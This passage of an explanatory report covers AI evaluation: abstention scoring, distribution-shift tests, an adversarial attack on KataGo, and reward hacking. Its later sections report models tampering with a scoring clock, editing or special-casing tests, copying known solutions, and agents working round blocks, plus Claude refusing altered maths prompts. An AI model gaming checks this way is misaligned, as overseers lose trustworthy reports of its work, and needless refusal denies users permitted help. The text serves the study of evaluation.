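A three-level reward also accounts for cases where the model doesn't know the answer, for instance by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) found that with fixed values like these, a model can start abstaining on almost everything early in training and never recover.

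The cause is the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If 15 of 16 attempts at a hard question are wrong and one is "I don't know", the formula Gnani used gives the abstention an advantage of 4 and each wrong answer about −0.27, so training pushes strongly towards abstaining. Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 doesn't change these advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks in proportion to the gap between them. The penalty that sets the confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' derivation therefore has no effect in groups without a right answer. Once every attempt is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning from that question, even if more practice would have taught it the answer.

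Training can avoid this outcome by rewarding models for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward across several models and datasets, and found that it gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

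### Recent models on tests that penalise wrong answers

Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's evaluation of o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini answered almost everything on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The later GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a ranking by accuracy would put the less reliable o4-mini first.

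*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports an experiment on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply that this check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of the questions and its right answers from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

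The researchers then told the models how the test would score abstentions. When the scoring was equivalent to losing 1 point per error, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 points out of 100, without retraining or a consistency check. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. Telling a model the rule changes its behaviour, but the model also needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right, and these four were overconfident.

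In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a prominent public test that penalises wrong answers (Artificial Analysis, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows results that Artificial Analysis published for the first version of the test over the following months. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score.

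| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost half fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro, and about the same number of right ones. Greater knowledge can't explain that improvement, so the newer model must have become better at declining to answer. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time, but gave nearly as many wrong answers as Gemini 3 Pro. In a later Artificial Analysis table, OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. We can't tell from the scores whether the developers changed their rewards, data or system prompts.

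Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, and Fable 5.1 has 46 despite having the highest accuracy, 68%. Fable 5.1 therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. If each error deducted 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With that penalty, answering would raise a model's expected score only if it were more than 75% confident, compared with 50% under the current scoring.

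The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including abstentions. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, so when it didn't give a right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the first version of the benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

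### Gaps in knowledge

One objection to changing the scoring rule is that it doesn't teach a model anything. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses at the other 40 and gets four of them right. If errors were penalised, it would abstain on all 40. The user would avoid 36 false answers and lose four correct ones, but would still have no answer to those 40 questions.

Kalai and colleagues' own analysis of pre-training supports the objection. They show that, under simplified conditions, a pre-trained model should hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training can replace those errors with "I don't know", but supplying the missing dates takes more data or a search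 tool. When a search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when it is uncertain. The argument is sound for invented facts, but it also counts a model that always abstains as a success, even though that model is unhelpful. A test therefore needs to reward right answers as well as penalise wrong ones.

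The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A benchmark can state its penalty in the question, but people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly would have to work out from an ordinary request how much harm a mistake would do.

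## How the same skill holds up under changed conditions

Even a benchmark with a sound scoring rule contains only some of the cases in which people need a skill. GPT-4.1 could read ordinary clock faces fairly well, for example, but its average error rose to about an hour when the hands looked different. Researchers measure such losses with distribution-shift tests, in which they test the same skill on different cases.

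A drop in accuracy under changed conditions means little by itself, because the new cases may be harder. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%. If people drop from 95% to 76% on the same cases, the new cases are harder for everyone. If people drop only to 94%, the model has probably learned something narrower than the skill. When nobody has tested people, researchers can compare how far different models drop instead.

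### New photographs for an old test

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting their models to score higher on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and many suspected that the models had come to fit those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

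Every model scored lower on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, so chance could account for only about one point of the drop.

That left two explanations, which predict different things about newer models. If researchers had fitted their models to the old pictures, newer models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones, because they came after more rounds of adjustment. In fact, the results on ImageNet lay close to the line

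new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models recovered their original scores almost exactly. A small difference in how people chose the pictures had lowered the models' accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

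The newer models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, which Recht and colleagues describe as better robustness. But on CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of a much older method less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similarly strong relationships in other kinds of image recognition, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. They held for models with different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, but were weaker for some artificially altered versions of CIFAR-10 and for a set of tissue images. On most of these tasks, raising the measured score also raised performance on the changed cases, but given the exceptions, nobody can assume this will happen in a new setting.

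Training can usually produce many models that do about equally well on the test set, so the test score can't be used to choose between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Two networks that differ only in the random numbers that started their training may tie on the test set, yet perform differently on a stress test, such as one with degraded pictures.

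This is compatible with the straight lines in the image tests. On changed cases, a model that scores 80% on the benchmark will usually still beat one that scores 60%, but two models that both score 80% may perform differently. A buyer choosing between leading models is usually comparing models with similar scores, which is where the benchmark helps least.

### A sepsis model that relied on doctors' suspicions

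Changed conditions can affect patients' care in hospitals. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that regularly updates its estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported that its sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 76–83%. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 50%. A 2021 study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine found an AUC of 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, but an alert meant only a 12%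 chance that the patient had sepsis or would develop it during the stay. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

Epic and the researchers had measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from a doctor's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The drop to 63% therefore reflects changes in the hospital, the definition and the timing.

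The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of how the model's accuracy depended on timing. The researchers took the risk scores that the model had already given 77,000 adults and changed only which scores they counted. Accuracy was 87% with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as antibiotics, which were among its inputs. Such signs raise the accuracy score but appear too late to warn anyone.

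The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 47% to 83%. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

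Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on each hospital's own data, with a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions during 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92% for the new version and from 65% to 84% for the old one. When they counted only the scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 80–90%, so Epic seems to have fixed most of this fault.

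The new version still needs checking in each hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a risk score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would miss many more cases. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that step. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

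### A Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any person. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by surrounding it completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

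Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's network to see how KataGo would reply.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game while the adversary is ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule about passing and trained another adversary. The new adversary let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, apparently before KataGo detected the threat. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

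The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, who can see what it is doing. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and beaten several superhuman programs with it.

KataGo's win rate could not show the weakness because ordinary opponents almost never create these positions. The ring strategy works badly against anyone who anticipates it, so strong players avoid it. If one game in 10,000 reached such a position and KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points.

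Training didn't reveal the flaw either, because KataGo learned by playing against itself and both sides misjudged the rings in the same way. Neither side attacked a ring it wrongly rated as safe, so KataGo lost few games that might have corrected the mistake. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training may stop well short of that.

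KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the retrained program. It no longer lost to the original adversary, but it lost to new ones. One of these won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Deeper search helped, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 positions. After the developer added positions from the latest attacks to the training, another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions.

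Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough repair. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary trained against KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final version's computing power, still used another kind of ring to win 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move, well above the level needed for superhuman play. People find the differences between the rings slight and can defend against all of them with about the same effort, but KataGo's defence against one kind carried over poorly to others.

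Replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type didn't remove the weakness, which leaves self-play as a likely cause. If so, KataGo had the right reward but trained on too few kinds of position. It was rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its users want, whereas a billing code was a poor stand-in for sepsis.

These results describe KataGo's worst case. The rings hardly matter to someone using it to analyse ordinary games, but they matter a great deal when an opponent chooses the positions. A benchmark average does not measure how well it performs in that situation.

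### Altered mathematics problems

Researchers look for similar weaknesses in language models by rewriting problems from well-known tests. GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, turned problems from the school mathematics test GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models scored lower when only the numbers changed, and much lower when a problem included an extra statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists several earlier tests in which small changes to the questions also lowered scores considerably.

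A drop in score on reworded problems can mean that a model had memorised some of the original answers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites re-tests that control for contamination and attribute part of the drop to memorisation. In that case, the original score exaggerated the model's skill, and the reworded problems give a better estimate of it.

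The altered problem may also be harder. Researchers can deal with this by separating changes that leave the original solution method working from changes that make it fail. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes MATH-Perturb, a benchmark that makes both kinds of change to the hardest problems in the MATH test, calling the first kind simple edits and the second kind hard edits.

Suppose the original problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, which a simple formula gives at once. Changing 100 to 120 would be a simple edit, while asking for the sum of only the prime numbers up to 100 would be a hard edit, because the formula no longer applies. A model that fails after the simple edit probably didn't have a reliable method. If it fails after the hard edit, it may have still applied the old formula, or the new problem may be harder for it, as it might be for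 a person.

More recent models are less affected by changes to the text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, altered automatically in 13 ways. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models did much worse, with average accuracy falling by up to 54% overall and by up to 100% under some of the changes.

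Not all of this reflects lost mathematical ability. Some of the changes disguise the text, for example with ciphers or reversals, so the model has to decode the problem before solving it. People would find that harder too, and we would need their scores on the benchmark to know how much harder. A refusal also lowers Claude's score without showing that it can't do the mathematics.

Another experiment in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* gave models several unaltered, unrelated problems to solve one after another in a single conversation. Publicly available models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on the later problems. The proposed explanation is that the working for earlier problems interferes with solving later ones. A benchmark that starts a new conversation for every question can't detect this decline, although people often ask a chatbot several things in a row.

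### Walking to the car wash

The car-wash question that Karpathy mentioned dates from February 2026, when a Mastodon user called Kévin posted it. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Their answers did not account for the car needing to be at the car wash.

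*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) was written for Opper, a company that sells access to models and tools for improving their answers. Eleven of the models said "drive" on the first attempt. In a second test of ten attempts per model, only five said it every time, and 33 never did. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the ordinary version was never right, so reasoning seems to have helped here, unlike on ClockBench. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it is a regression on a single question.

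Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question through an online platform, and 71.5% chose "drive". The other 28.5% may have answered carelessly or suspected a trick. Whatever the reason, a model that fails this question does no worse on it than those people did.

Some of the right answers were also suspect. In the first test, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories, which a person has to replace with food that takes energy to produce. In the second test, it gave the same argument ten times and chose "walk" each time.

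*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, includes other questions with an unstated physical requirement, and models answered 40% of them correctly on average. The suggested explanation is that models default to walking because it is the sensible choice for nearly all short trips in the training data, even though they have learned that a car wash needs a car. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to the prominence of the distance in the question. If these explanations are right, the failure comes from common patterns in text, and rewards for mathematics or code need not have caused it.

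### Removing the hidden requirement

A model may answer "drive" because it accounts for the need to have the car at the car wash, or because it favours driving in general. Removing that requirement can show which. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The model's answer would change to "walk" if it had accounted for the requirement, but would stay "drive" if it favoured driving in general.

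They first examined seven models whose weights are public, so they could read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked about both a car wash and a coffee shop. A model that fully accounted for needing the car at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both destinations, and needing the car only shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models favoured walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

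The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving at every distance, but only because it had so little preference for walking to begin with. Li and colleagues score a preference as the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". For coffee 10 metres away, the model's score was 0.9, which means it would choose walking about 71% of the time. For a car wash, the score was lower by 2.5 on average, or about −1.6, which means roughly an 83% chance of driving.

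Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions, to test commercial models. The two versions of each question differ by a small edit that removes a hidden requirement. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which is easy to carry, so the better choice changes. The models chose between two options seven times for each version. The table shows how often they picked the option that the hidden requirement calls for.

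| | Requirement present | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

The difference between the first two columns measures how well the choice follows the requirement. A model that always picked the same option would score zero, even if it got every question in the first column right. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the ordinary questions but fourth on the difference. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present, so a test with only first-column questions overrates all of them.

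Li and colleagues designed the pairs so that harder or ambiguous wording couldn't explain the results. The two versions of a question differ in length by a quarter of a word on average. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and a question stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the answer. Reviewers also compared the two versions to make sure only the intended fact had changed. The list of questions was final before any model was tested on it. The human scores are somewhat inflated, though, because the same people's agreement decided which questions stayed in.

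The researchers also added a sentence to some questions, either stating the requirement ("the couch is far too heavy to carry") or giving an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as the couch's colour. The irrelevant detail made almost no difference. Stating the requirement improved Llama 4 Scout's choices by 16 percentage points compared with adding the irrelevant detail. So the model can use the fact when the question states it, and a longer question doesn't make its choices worse.

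The versions of the ten models available in July 2026 still made the original mistake. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car wash, they chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, only 46% of their answers were "drive".

### Fixes that disappear when the cases change

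Poor prompting might explain the failures, so Li and colleagues tried several prompts. On an earlier set of 500 questions, asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised the share of questions it got right on all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the CORE-100 pairs, the same prompt barely changed its accuracy when a requirement was present, and made it apply requirements that were absent more often, by 5 percentage points.

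The two sets differ in format and scoring, so the pairs don't prove that the first improvement was an illusion. But of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis, only one produced a reliable gain, of 4 points. Another prompt told the model to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then applied absent requirements 31 points more often, but testing only the ordinary questions would have missed this harm because it still answered nearly all of them correctly.

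Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark answers to CORE-100 after telling it which hidden requirement each pair was about. When the requirement was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes in 480 answers. If a developer used the first grader as a reward, training would push the model to answer as if absent requirements were present.

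## Scores that rise without the task being done

Training against a faulty grader can raise a system's score without the system doing the task. In the best-known example, from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. Players normally try to finish the race, but the points come from hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle through the same three targets without finishing, and scored more than it would have by racing.

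This is a simple case of specification gaming. Rogero (2026) surveyed reward hacking for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI. According to the survey, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, early programs like this one found their exploits more or less by accident. Recent language models sometimes write in their reasoning that they intend to fool the grader.

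### Whether the system could have done the task

The boat's score doesn't show whether the program could have raced. If it couldn't steer round the course, the high score hid a missing skill. If it could, but circling scored more points, a different reward might have been enough to fix the problem.

Researchers can tell whether a system lacks a skill or just didn't use it by closing the loophole and testing again. For the boat-racing program, that would mean giving points only for progress along the course and retraining it, because it had mostly practised going in circles. Researchers can often retest a language model without retraining it, by locking the test files or removing the stored answers and then setting the same task. If the model now solves the task, it already had the skill.

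If the model fails, its earlier score was too high, but the reason for the failure is still unclear. The task may be too hard for it, or it may have gamed the task throughout training and never practised it properly. Training another copy without the loophole would help show which explanation is right.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared training runs with and without software that blocked a shortcut. Rogero presents the results as evidence that training reinforces successful gaming. Some of the blocked agents tried other commands to get round the restriction, so researchers have to check that a block closes the loophole.

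The same uncertainty affects some recent benchmark scores. Cursor, which makes programming software, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts instead of working one out. Opus might have solved many of those problems without looking anything up, so the 63% doesn't measure how many were beyond its ability.

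### How far a model can safely optimise a proxy

Gaming a reward model can be harder to spot than a boat going in circles. The answers may become longer and more polished while their content gets worse. Detecting this requires a measure of quality that isn't used in training, such as separate human ratings, which are expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is called over-optimisation.

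The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As *n* grows, the selected answers move further from what the model would usually write. Gao and colleagues measured this distance, *d*, as the square root of the KL divergence, and found that

gold score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*).

Here *α* sets how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*).

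For example, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best of about 6 answers has an average gold score of 0.75, and the best of about 147 has an average of 1. The best of about 22,000 averages 0.75 again, although its proxy score is the highest of the three. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed *d* × (*α* − *β* × log *d*), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method may not be safe for the other.

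The turning point depended mainly on the proxy. Larger reward models had a lower *β* in reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also improved the gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers had little effect on the turning point. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, but the researchers tested only those two sizes.

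In a later experiment, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper's proposed formula, which accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier version of the model had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from that version, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

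Replacing the proxy during training may work better, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed. If a developer splits a run into *k* equal parts and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the final gold score will be *β* × *d* × log *k* higher. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that *α* and *β* stay the same in every part, but did not test it.

### Why the gold score falls

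Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise follow bell curves of equal spread. Answers that score 2 points higher on the proxy are then 1 point better on average, so quality still rises with the score, at half the rate.

The quality of answers falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as optimisation changes the answers. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, at which point extra length no longer helps and may do harm.

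Optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always affect quality in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Quality can also stay level while the score rises. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

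The gold model is also only a stand-in for human raters. Gao and colleagues could measure how far the proxy differed from the gold model, but not how far people's ratings differ from what those people want.

### Rewards based on a list of criteria

Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results no program can check. Each question has a list of criteria, and a language model judges which ones the answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

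Some criteria are easy to satisfy without improving the answer. One rubric is for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Requiring the correct age range is sensible, but the rubric also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and at least two uses each of two names for the injury.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts for which physicians had written rubrics. GPT-4o mini graded these answers to give the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to give the gold score.

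The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing, to 72%. In a separate run on science questions, the gold score fell more steeply, dropping 21.5 points from its peak to about 46%.

Even if Claude is a stricter judge, a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Claude's errors could have changed with the style of the answers, so Yang and colleagues also looked at the answers themselves. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the maximum length. This makes a real loss of quality the more likely explanation.

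The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to a given prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. The table compares ordinary training with runs that dropped about half of the criteria.

| | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
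|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Average reward on training questions, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Rubric dropout prevented only part of the loss. On science questions, the gold score still fell by 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without dropout, and finished near 53%. Stopping training when the gold score peaked would have preserved far more, but a developer can't identify the peak without a gold score. The reward on the training questions was almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer could not have used it to detect the difference.

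The medical gain could be due to chance. Most results come from single runs, but Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version twice with half the criteria dropped. Its late gold scores averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gain is more convincing because it appeared at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

Where dropout helped, it mostly preserved the content of the answers. At step 600, the medical model trained with dropout met 44.0% of the criteria for considering the patient's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout. On the communication criteria, the results were almost equal, at 35.9% with dropout and 35.4% without.

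### Coding tests with no honest solution

In coding tasks, models can exploit the tests or the scoring software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that models such as OpenAI's o3 did this on research-engineering tasks. In one case, a model tampered with the clock used for scoring.

Rogero reproduces a table from that report showing gaming rates under different prompts. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with an added request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. All the rates in the table are multiples of 5, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt, so the differences could easily be chance. But the rate was at least 70% with every prompt.

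In ordinary tasks it can be hard to tell gaming from a real solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by altering the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the task description. For example, the description might require a function to return 2 while a test passes only if it returns 3. The researchers told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore means the model broke the instructions.

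GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one test had the wrong expected result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from LiveCodeBench where one test had the wrong expected result, it passed 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs.

These rates measure how often a model games a test when it has no honest way to pass. They don't show how often GPT-5 games ordinary tasks, many of which it can solve properly. Models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks, possibly because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

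The researchers also tried restricting access to the tests. When models could read the tests but not change them, they solved the original problems about as well as before, and Claude Opus 4.1 gamed the impossible ones less often. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost zero, but also lowered scores on the original problems. Part of that drop may come from losing useful information, since tests also help programmers find their mistakes.

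Instructions had a much larger effect here than in METR's table. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from over 85% to 33%. In the SWE-bench version, letting a model report a faulty task and stop reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests much of GPT-5's gaming came from having no acceptable way to give up.

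The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models game more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models gamed less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models gamed less.

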